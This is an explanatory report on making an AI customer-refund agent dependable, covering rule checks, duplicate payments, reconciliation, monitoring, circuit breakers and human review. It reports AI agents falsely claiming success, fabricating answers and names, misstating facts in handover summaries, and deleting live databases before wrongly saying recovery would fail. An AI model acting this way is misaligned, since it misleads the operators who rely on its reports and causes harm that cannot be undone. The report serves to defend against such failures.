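Language models also make factual errors that code avoids. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review about 160 tool calls, and its verdicts differed from those of their hand-written rules on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model made a factual error. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. Three disagreements came from errors in the code, and nearly all the rest were about how to interpret the policy.

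It therefore makes sense for the shop to check dates, amounts and accounts in code, and to use a second model for conditions that appear only in the conversation. The shop can also move some of those conditions into code. If customers have to press a button to accept a refund, the software can check for the recorded click instead of interpreting what they wrote.

### What rule checks miss

An agent with 100% conformance has followed the rules as written. If a shop mistakenly enters a refund window of 300 days instead of 30, the software will approve refunds on day 299.

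Translating a policy into code can introduce more such errors, particularly when a language model does it. Yu and colleagues had a mid-sized model turn written policies into rules. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests for overdue bills, and would have refused 47 of 49 requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Another rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the tools for identifying customers. Without the researchers' automatic tests of the rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work at all. The reversed telecom rule passed those tests, and the researchers caught it only by replaying past conversations, much as the shop did with its delivery-date rule.

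A rule can also be missing from the checks. Yu and colleagues' checks reduced the share of retail changes that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, measured against a separate set of hand-written rules. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 involved one of two rules that the translation had left out, including the rule about where refunds may go.

Some conditions are hard to state formally. For example, the order record has no field for "damaged on arrival". The shop could define it as a photo uploaded within 48 hours of delivery, which is precise but only tests whether a photo was uploaded in time. All 90 customers who send fake photos each day could pass, while an honest customer who opened the parcel after a week's holiday would fail. A model could judge the photo and pass the result to the rule check, but then the refund would depend on a model's judgment again, and only the caps would be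 certain to hold.

The records a rule checks may be wrong. Even a correctly written 30-day rule would not have caught the overwritten delivery dates that the shop found in its replay. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the records while the agent is working, but in a real shop, staff, couriers and other agents change them all day.

Rule checks also act only on tool calls, so they don't stop an agent from promising a refund it can't pay or inventing a reason to refuse one. In Sankar and colleagues' tests of customer service and travel agents, attacks that worked through the agent's words succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checker and 41.0% without it. AWS plans to let Dogwood rules state what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ. The shop can do something similar now by making refusal a tool call. If the agent tries to refuse a request that passes all seven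 checks, the software can send the case to a person.

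## Detecting, stopping and undoing errors

Rule checks determine whether a refund is allowed, but they don't ensure that the shop pays it exactly once. They also let wrong refunds through if the rule or the evidence is wrong, so some errors are found only after the agent has acted.

### A refund paid twice

A customer bought two $40 kettles in one order, and one arrived cracked. The agent requests a $40 refund and the payment system pays it, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The request times out, so the agent sends it again and the customer receives $80 in total. The shop's limit on total refunds per order doesn't block the second refund, because the customer paid $80 for the order.

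A timeout can mean that the request failed before it ran, is still running, or finished but doesn't show up yet. According to *RetryBench* (2026), retrying completes the task in the first case but can create a duplicate in the other two. The agent can check the payment ledger before retrying, but if the first request is still running, the ledger looks the same as if that request had failed.

An idempotency key, a unique label for one refund such as "order 123, kettle 1", makes the repeated request harmless. The payment system stores the label with the result, and if the same label arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. The label has to identify the kettle as well as the order. Otherwise, if the second kettle breaks a week later, the payment system will treat a legitimate refund as a repeat and not pay it.

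*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks with faults in services such as billing, email and ticketing. When the action succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the first request was still running and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of cases, because no error prompted the models to check.

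Waiting longer before the check helps only if the shop knows how long a request can take. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour still caused duplicates in 16% of cases. Offering a key on every write action lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1". The shop's own software should therefore create the key, so that the model can't omit or change it.

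Keys also need support from the receiving system. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 12 business tasks and had them attach keys to every write action. Only three of the receiving services recognised the keys, so the share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%. There were no duplicates in the three tasks where the keys worked. Before letting an agent retry payments, the shop should check its payment provider's documentation and then test a repeated request.

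### A payment without a record

The payment may also succeed just before the order database goes down, which leaves the refund unrecorded. The shop then needs to complete the record rather than take the money back, since the refund was correct.

It can do this by writing "refund pending" and the key into the order before it pays. A repair program looks every ten minutes for refunds still pending and sends each request again with the same key. If the payment had already gone through, the provider returns the original confirmation, and if it hadn't, the provider pays now. Either way, the program can then mark the order as refunded.

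If the payment fails permanently, perhaps because the customer has closed the card, the shop has to run compensating actions, which reverse the effects of the steps the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent marked the refund as pending and then booked a courier to collect the broken kettle. The software cancels the courier, removes the pending mark and escalates the case. Database engineers call this arrangement a saga, and it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An email telling the customer that the money has been sent can't be reversed, so it should come last.

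*SagaLLM* (2025) adapted sagas to AI agents by storing the inputs, outputs and context of each step so that the step can be reversed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, which the model may invent. A refund agent has only a few write actions, so the shop can easily define each reversal in advance. Reversals need rule checks too, because a faulty one can also move money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, requires separate authorisation for reversals.

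### Comparing the agent's claims with the ledger

Every night, the shop can use idempotency keys to match three lists: what the agent told customers, what the order database shows and what the payment provider paid. This is called reconciliation, and accountants have long done it with bank statements.

| Agent's claim | Order record | Payment ledger | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded $40 | Refunded $40 | $40 once | None |
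| Refunded $40 | Refunded $40 | $40 twice | Retry without a working key |
| Refunded $40 | Not refunded | $40 once | Record failed after the payment |
| Refunded $40 | Not refunded | Nothing | Customer never received the money |
| Refused | Not refunded | $40 once | Payment outside the normal process |

Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 5,826 τ²-bench airline and retail conversations by models from late 2025 and early 2026. The agents failed the task in 1,288 conversations, and in about 46% of those failures, or about one in ten of all conversations, their last message still claimed success. In one, the agent said it had refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of the refund. Advani identified false claims mainly by their wording, so some of the other agents may have done something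 real but wrong.

The problem was much rarer in telecom support, at 3% of failures, probably because the simulated customer could check the result. Duplicated actions are also hard to spot from what the agent writes. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of cases where they had duplicated an action.

Asking another language model to read the conversations is a poor substitute for reconciliation. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to classify the work as done when the agent's closing message was confident. Matching software checks for the payment itself, regardless of the message's tone.

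Reconciliation can't detect a refund for a kettle that was never broken, because all three lists agree that the shop paid $40 once.

### How well agents notice a failed tool

Agents handle a failure much better when the tool reports it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. The lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling them to check every result made no difference.

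Agents are especially likely to give confident wrong answers when a tool returns incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused faults in real files, databases and a local web server while four agents worked on tasks such as adding up revenue. The agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of these runs, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate of confident wrong or unsupported answers averaged 38% across models. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, the agents usually said they couldn't answer.

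Written advice seems better at making an agent admit a failure than at helping it recover. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that adding one sentence that named a failure state the agent could report instead of an answer made dishonest answers about ten times rarer. But when Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, gave three older models a list of unfinished steps after a fault, success rates changed by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder. The model that got worse had often stopped after a temporary error it could have waited out. A revised version of the advice helped that model, while two newer models already completed every task that could be completed.

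Code that checks the agent's answer against the tool results is more dependable. Kaynar and colleagues combined such checks with a stronger model that supervised the agent's steps. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. In an earlier version, the supervising model judged by itself whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

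If an order has two items and the database returns one, the shop's order lookup should report "1 of 2 items received" as an error instead of passing on the incomplete order. The shop can also test the agent before release by causing such faults deliberately. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's normal run and repeats it with one altered response. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 such tests and the weakest passed 77.

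### What can be undone

Sah and colleagues sort actions into reversible (the company can cancel them completely), compensatable (it can offset them with another action) and irreversible. An action can move from one class to another within hours.

| Action | How far the shop can undo it |
|---|---|
| Changing an order note | Fully, if the database keeps the old version |
| Approving a refund that the shop pays out overnight | Fully, until the payment run |
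| Issuing store credit | Fully, until the customer spends it |
| Cutting a price | For future sales only |
| Ordering 500 kettles | Partly, by cancelling for a fee or reselling them |
| Paying $40 to a customer's card | Only by asking for the money back |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Hardly at all once someone else has the job |
| Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Not at all |

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes that compensation also leaves a period before the reversal runs when other systems can see and use the wrong result. If the agent wrongly prices a kettle at $4 for an hour, restoring the old price does not reverse the sales made during that hour.

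A delay can make a dangerous action reversible. If the shop collects approved refunds and pays them the following evening, it can cancel a whole day's refunds when monitoring finds a fault in the morning. Customers wait up to a day longer, although card refunds often take several days anyway.

The PocketOS case shows how much such a delay matters. An agent deleted the software company's database in nine seconds through an old interface of its hosting provider, Railway, that did not delay deletions. Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But Railway's chief executive recovered it within 30 minutes of hearing from PocketOS's founder, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on deletions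 to the old interface.

Other customers can't count on the same treatment. In *Database Recovery* on Railway's support forum, persone950, who had no backup, asked for help with a live database deleted by mistake. An automated reply said that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

An agent can also be wrong about whether its action can be undone. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that restoring it wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a way to return to an earlier checkpoint. A company should therefore test its recovery procedure in advance and write it down where staff can find it.

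Recovery also has a deadline. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on one of its plans can restore a live database to any point in the last seven days. A fault that goes unnoticed for 21 days, like the one in the shop's first example, would have begun two weeks before the earliest point they could restore.

An agent's mistaken sales are easiest to reverse before any goods leave the shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a vending agent that sold everything for $1 during a "Happy Hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that the goods would have cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. It later cancelled orders from the promotion, which it could do because it had not yet bought the goods. It had also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

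### Watching the approval rate

To notice a fault in time to reverse it, the shop needs to know what a normal day looks like. Its agent approves about 70% of the 10,000 daily requests on its own, and staff approve roughly another 10% after escalation. Even if nothing is wrong, the agent's rate varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.46 percentage points

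A common threshold for an alarm is three standard errors, here about 1.4 points. Chance alone produces a larger deviation, up or down, on about one day a year.

If a fault adds 200 wrong approvals a day, as in the shop's first example, the approval rate rises by 2 points to 72%. A rise of that size has about a 92% chance of triggering the alarm on the first day.

A fault that adds 20 wrong approvals a day raises the rate by only 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from the daily variation. The shop would have to average about 47 days of decisions before 0.2 points equalled three standard errors, and by then it would have lost $47,000. Errors this small are easier to find through reconciliation or random checks by staff.

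The formula also assumes that every day brings the same mix of requests. But more people return presents in January, and a faulty batch of kettles can justifiably raise the approval rate. The shop should measure how much its rate varied on comparable past days. If the typical variation is 1 point instead of 0.46, the alarm threshold has to be a 3-point change, and the 2-point fault will usually go undetected on any one day.

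### Why the total can look normal

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall approval rate. Suppose an agent approves 70% of 2,000 daily refund requests about kitchen goods and 70% of 2,000 about clothing, until an update raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 60%. The agent now pays 200 undeserved refunds a day and refuses 200 valid ones, but the overall rate is still 70%. The change is obvious within each category, because each rate has moved by 10 percentage points and its standard error is only about 1 point.

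Monitoring only the overall approval rate can also miss a large error in a small category. If the agent starts approving 90% of the 500 daily requests that involve gift cards, up from 70%, the overall rate rises by 1 point, which is too little to trigger the alarm. Monitoring gift cards separately would catch the error, because the 20-point rise exceeds that category's threshold of about 6 points.

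The shop should therefore calculate separate rates by product, customer group and type of request, such as damaged, late or missing goods. Separating customers by the language they write in is also worthwhile, because a change of model may affect them differently. But more rates mean more false alarms. With 50 separate rates and a threshold of three standard errors, chance alone causes about one false alarm a week. The shop can raise the threshold for small categories, or wait for a second unusual day before acting on them.

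### Circuit breakers

A rate calculated daily is too slow to catch a sudden failure. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop that halts one type of action when its rate or cost passes a set limit. Ordinary software has to operate the breaker, since a faulty agent may not detect the fault or follow an instruction to stop.

The shop could halt automatic refunds whenever the agent has approved more than 80% of the last 500 requests. The normal rate is 70%, and 80% is almost five standard errors above it, so chance alone should almost never trigger a halt. If a bad update pushes the approval rate to 90%, the rate over the last 500 requests passes 80% after about 250 new ones, or 36 minutes at the shop's usual pace. By then the agent has paid about 50 extra refunds, worth $2,500. Over a full day, the same fault would cost $100,000. Knight Capital, by contrast, relied on its staff to find the fault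 by hand.

When the breaker trips, the agent can still answer questions and look up orders, but new refunds have to wait. The software should let payments that have already started finish, because cutting them off would leave half-completed refunds, which are hard to repair. The shop also needs a plan for the waiting refunds. The agent normally approves about 290 an hour, and at three minutes each, it would take 15 staff to keep up. Meanwhile, a simple program could pay the clearest cases, such as returns of unopened goods that have already reached the warehouse.

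The 80% limit catches only excessive approvals. A second breaker could trip if the approval rate falls below 60%, since an agent that suddenly refuses everyone harms customers just as quickly.

### Shadow mode and gradual release

The shop can find many faults before the agent controls any money. In shadow mode, the agent decides every live request, but only the clerks' decisions take effect. Unlike a replay of old requests, shadow mode tests the agent on current products, promotions and delivery problems.

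The shop could keep the agent in shadow mode for at least two weeks and until staff have rechecked 3,000 randomly chosen decisions without finding a serious error, such as a refund to the wrong person. If n independent cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 cases, that limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 10 serious errors a day at full volume. To lower the limit to one a day, staff would have to recheck 30,000 decisions without finding a serious error.

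Some faults can't appear in shadow mode. The agent sends no payments, so it can't pay anything twice. Customers answer the clerk's questions instead of the agent's, so they can't learn which stories the agent accepts.

A gradual release exposes these faults while they affect fewer customers. In the first week, the agent handles 1% of customers, or about 100 requests a day, and staff check every decision. The approval rate is of little use at this stage because, with 100 requests, even a 13-point change could be chance. In the second week, the agent handles 10%, and the shop compares its approval rate with the rate for everyone else. After seven days, three standard errors of the difference are about 1.7 points. If the gap is larger than that, the shop returns to the previous arrangement until it understands why. Otherwise, it extends the agent to 50% of customers and then to all of them.

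A fault that adds 2 points to the approval rate costs $7,000 in that second week, compared with $70,000 if the agent had handled everyone. Comparing the two groups in the same week also removes the influence of seasons and promotions, which affect both. The shop should assign customers to the groups permanently. If it assigned each request at random, a refused customer could try again and might reach the more lenient system.

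### A useful decision log

Once an alarm goes off, staff have to find out which decisions were wrong. For each decision, the log should contain the customer's messages, every tool call with its exact input and response, and the result of each rule check. It should also record the idempotency key, the payment reference, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

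*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that a courier's system sent wrong delivery dates on 3 March, staff can use these links to list every refund that relied on those dates, instead of rechecking all 10,000 of that day's decisions. However, only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an action.

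An agent's summary can't replace the original tool responses. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the customer's profile, where the membership was listed as "regular", but then handed the case to a person and presented the Gold membership as fact in its summary. This passed the benchmark because the agent had changed nothing in the database. A staff member who read only the summary would probably have granted compensation that the customer wasn't owed.

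The log should also include the agent's explanation of its decision, but as a claim to check. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing what determined the decision. In one of Andon Labs' vending businesses, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b wrote that a team of specialists reviewed its prices. When asked for their names, it wrote in its reasoning that it had no names, and then made up four. Explanations can also mislead by omission. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers.

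A complete log allows a better test of the agent's reasons, similar to a counterfactual audit, in which staff run the same request several times on a copy of the system, with and without one detail. Suppose the agent usually approves a refund for a cracked kettle when the customer threatens to leave a bad review, but usually refuses it when staff delete the threat. The threat then influenced the decision, even if the recorded explanation mentions only the cracked kettle.

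## What human reviewers should see and how much they catch

A human checkpoint is a point in the workflow where a person must approve, or can stop, what the agent proposes. The shop already has one, since a staff member approves every refund above $100 before the agent pays it. Approval in advance can prevent the whole loss, but it also makes honest customers wait.

The shop could also have staff watch the agent's conversations and take over when one goes wrong. This delays few customers, but someone has to notice the problem in time. Alternatively, staff can review decisions afterwards. By then it is usually too late to stop a payment, unless the shop delays its payments, but staff may find a faulty rule before it causes another 200 wrong payments.

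### Which refunds are worth checking

Reviewing a case before the agent acts pays for itself if

chance of error × cost of error × catch rate > cost of review

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and stops. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors, and each review takes eight minutes at $30 an hour, or $4. In the first example, the shop's agent wrongly approved 2% of all requests, at an average of $50 each. Reviewing a request would therefore save an average of 0.02 × $50 × 0.7 = $0.70, far less than the $4 it costs.

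Some requests are much riskier than average. Suppose the shop ranks each day's requests by risk, using signs such as a missing delivery scan or a flagged photo. The riskiest 500 contain 60% of the 200 wrong approvals, and the next 500 contain another 15%.

| Requests reviewed | Cost of review | Wrong approvals among them | Stopped | Money saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $40,000 | 200 | 140 | $7,000 | −$33,000 |
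| Riskiest 500 | $2,000 | 120 | 84 | $4,200 | +$2,200 |
| Next riskiest 500 | $2,000 | 30 | 21 | $1,050 | −$950 |

Checking everything costs $40,000 to address a $10,000 loss. Checking only the riskiest 500 makes money, but checking the next 500 as well reduces that gain.

Reviewing a $50 refund breaks even when the chance of error is 11%. Claims with photos flagged by the shop's detector are well above that threshold, because 36% of those photos are fake. The threshold is lower for larger refunds. At the average error rate of 2%, a review pays for itself once the refund exceeds about $286. By this estimate, the shop's existing $100 limit is rather low, unless larger refunds attract more fraud, which they may well do.

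The formula leaves out the reviewers' own wrongful refusals. If they refuse 5% of the 380 correct refunds among the riskiest 500, 19 honest customers a day are denied money they are owed. The result also depends heavily on the catch rate, which few companies measure. If reviewers catch less than a third of the errors, checking even the riskiest 500 costs more than it saves.

### Harms that the formula misses

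A wrongful refusal saves the shop $50, so a formula that counts only the shop's own losses will never justify reviewing refusals. If the wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group, the shop may also be breaking discrimination law, and the cost of reviews would be a poor defence. Reviews of single cases rarely reveal such a pattern, so the shop needs to compare wrongful refusal rates between groups and decide in advance how large a gap will make it withdraw the agent.

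The risk ranking can itself be unfair. If it uses postcodes or old risk flags, honest customers from one neighbourhood will wait for a reviewer more often than those from another.

Expected loss is also a poor guide when the harm can't be undone. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the shop's records, at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss is $2, so a $4 review seems wasteful, but a single such loss could close the shop. A person should therefore approve every action that could do irreversible harm, whatever its estimated risk, or the agent shouldn't have the tool at all. The same rule applies to rejecting a job applicant.

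### Random checks

A risk ranking finds the kinds of error that somebody expected. In the example, 80 of the 200 wrong approvals are among the 9,500 requests that the ranking considers safe, and the shop needs a random sample to find them. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error rate is 2%, a random sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewing the sample costs $596, which the shop could pay out of the $2,200 it gains each day from the riskiest 500 cases.

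This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70%, they need 213 cases for the same chance of noticing an error. Errors are also rarer among the 9,500 supposedly safe requests, so even reviewers who catch every error would need 355 cases from that group.

Finding one error is weak evidence of how common errors are. A sample of 149 would contain at least one error 78% of the time even if the true rate were only 1%. A week of daily samples would give the shop 1,043 cases, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points.

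### Taking over from the agent at Alibaba

The best evidence on human intervention during a conversation comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran there from 15 to 31 August 2024, using data on 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and they handled all other chats themselves. The 345 workers in the control group handled every chat without the agent. Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker if a problem was too hard for the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

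The agent shortened the average duration across all chats by about 3%. It did not significantly change customer ratings or the share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days.

This average combines two opposite effects. In the standard chats, which made up 5.8% of the total, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the chats that workers still handled from start to finish, ratings rose by 0.09 points. The agent had taken over some of these workers' work, and they switched away from their remaining customers less often.

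Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled alone, to find out when human rescue worked. They treat their logarithmic estimates of duration directly as percentages, which distorts the large ones, so the table gives converted figures.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Customers returning with the same problem |
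|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker took over before any alarm | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (borderline) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

When the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, workers fully rescued the chat, though it took longer. They did much worse when the customer was already frustrated. They also seemed to try less hard in those chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. They asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

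Wang and colleagues suspect that workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond saving. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, proposes extra training, incentives and recognition for people who take on such customers. Pay may also have mattered, because workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, but the paper mentions no such bonus for the agent's chats. A long, careful attempt to save one of those chats apparently earned no more than a quick one. But pay can't fully explain the pattern, because workers made more effort after technical failures for the same pay.

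The comparison probably overstates the harm from late human intervention. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups but could not randomize how frustrated customers were. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but a customer angry enough to set off the alarm might also have rated a human poorly.

When nobody took over a chat from the agent, customers didn't return more often than after a chat with a person, so the agent apparently solved as many problems. But those who left a rating gave 0.86 points less on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. A shop therefore can't assume that customers are satisfied just because neither the software nor the worker stepped in.

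Alibaba's agent dates from 2024, and newer ones may frustrate fewer people, but intervening early seems likely to remain better than intervening late. The kettle shop could give customers a button to reach a person at any time, and escalate a case when the customer has to repeat a question, before they get frustrated.

The shop must also decide whether the same staff should supervise the agent and serve customers. Staff who only supervise might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the agent had already annoyed and could lose touch with ordinary cases. Combining the two jobs improved the other chats at Taobao, where workers handled about three conversations at once. Wang and colleagues did not test a specialist team, so its advantages are still speculative.

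### When reviewers copy a biased agent

Reviewers can also fail because the agent's advice changes their judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with help from simulated AI models. According to HR Dive, the participants chose among fictional, equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the model was neutral. When the model favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The effect was strongest for high-status jobs.

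TechRepublic reports that even people who rated the AI's advice as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias. An employer therefore can't rely on a warning about possible bias to prevent this.

The 90% figure is a maximum, and the task made the advice unusually easy to follow. Since all the candidates were equally qualified, participants never had to pick a worse one to follow the model's advice, and they had no fact that could prove the advice wrong. Someone reviewing a late refund can check the purchase date against the policy, so the experiment is more relevant to cases that depend on judgment, such as whether a customer's account of a cracked kettle is believable. HR Dive presents the result as a finding about recruiters, but the University of Washington (2025) refers to the participants only as people, so experienced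 recruiters might do better or worse.

The experiment also shows why approving decisions one at a time is a weak defence against discrimination. Each choice between two equal candidates was defensible on its own, and the bias appeared only in the totals.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions gradually "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask its users before running commands or changing files.

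According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They may not be careless, since most of the requests are probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a command.

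Anthropic tested people's attention by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these figures, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so tiredness might explain only part of the decline. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 70% in the shop's calculation.

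If the shop's reviewers did as badly as these testers, checking the riskiest 500 requests would save $816 a day and cost $2,000. Such reviewers would also add very little to a good automated check. The testers refused only six commands that Anthropic's check had let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

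The shop can detect some approval fatigue from the approval rate alone. Among the riskiest 500 requests, 120 approvals are wrong. If reviewers accept 97% of the 500, they refuse 15, so they miss at least 105 of the 120 errors.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger. But a plan does give them something to think about, whereas a refund amount beside an "Approve" button is easy to approve without thinking.

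A reviewer deciding on the $180 coffee machine refund request that the agent escalated should first see facts from the shop's own records, such as the purchase date, the delivery scan, the payment method and the customer's earlier refunds. The screen should also show that the $100 limit triggered the escalation. The reviewer then needs the customer's original messages and photos, because the agent's summary may contain a false claim, as when GPT-5 passed on an airline customer's invented Gold membership.

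The reviewer also needs to know what the agent has already promised and whether the shop can still cancel the payment. To make sure reviewers look at the photo before approving, the shop could require them to identify which part of the machine is broken.

The reviewer's screen should leave out the customer's name and hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If the reviewer and the agent disagree, the case goes to a colleague. Deciding first prevents the reviewer from simply adopting the agent's view, and it lets the shop count how often the two disagree.

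The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' University of Washington experiment chose evenly when they had no advice, but that doesn't show what happens when people decide first and see the advice later. Some might change a correct answer to match the agent's. Deciding independently also takes longer. If a review takes 12 minutes instead of eight, it costs $6, and reviewers have to catch at least half the errors among the riskiest 500 for the checks to pay for themselves.

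Hiding the recommendation helps less if reviewers know that every case in their queue looked suspicious. The shop can mix the 149 randomly chosen cases with the risky ones without labeling either kind.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The shop can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports do the same by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. Each day, the shop could add ten requests with known errors to the 500 that staff review. The software must cancel any planted refund that a reviewer approves, so that no money leaves the shop.

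The planted cases should be copies of errors the agent has made, because invented ones are often too easy to recognise. Some should be wrongful refusals, or staff will learn that refusing is always safe. After 20 days, the shop would have 200 results, enough to measure a 70% catch rate to within about six percentage points. With ten reviewers, that is only 20 results each, far too few to judge anyone individually.

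Ten extra reviews cost $40 a day, a low price for the number the routing calculation depends on. Planted errors may also make people more attentive, but this is less certain. Anthropic's experiment measured each person's attention only once and didn't examine whether regular tests improve it.

Limiting each person's workload should help, because the testers' catch rate fell as they reviewed more requests. If ten people shared the 500 reviews, each would have 50, or nearly seven hours' work at eight minutes per case. They would do better to alternate reviews with other tasks. But a lighter workload isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The shop would probably gain more by sending staff fewer harmless cases and giving them better information about the rest.

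Reviewers also need real authority to refuse. If approving takes one click while refusing requires a form and a supervisor's consent, busy staff will approve. A fixed fee per case, which Taobao's workers earned, can have the same effect because reviewers lose money when they investigate a difficult case. The shop should pay for that time and track how often managers reverse reviewers' decisions, because staff will soon stop refusing if most refusals are overruled.

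### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most of the new legal duties to involve a person in automated decisions have not yet taken effect. The main rule already in force is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

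A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. With a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Rejecting a job applicant can clearly have a significant effect, while refusing a $40 refund for a kettle probably doesn't. European data protection authorities have said that a token human step doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

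Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which include tools for screening job applicants but not ordinary refund agents. Developers must design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system.

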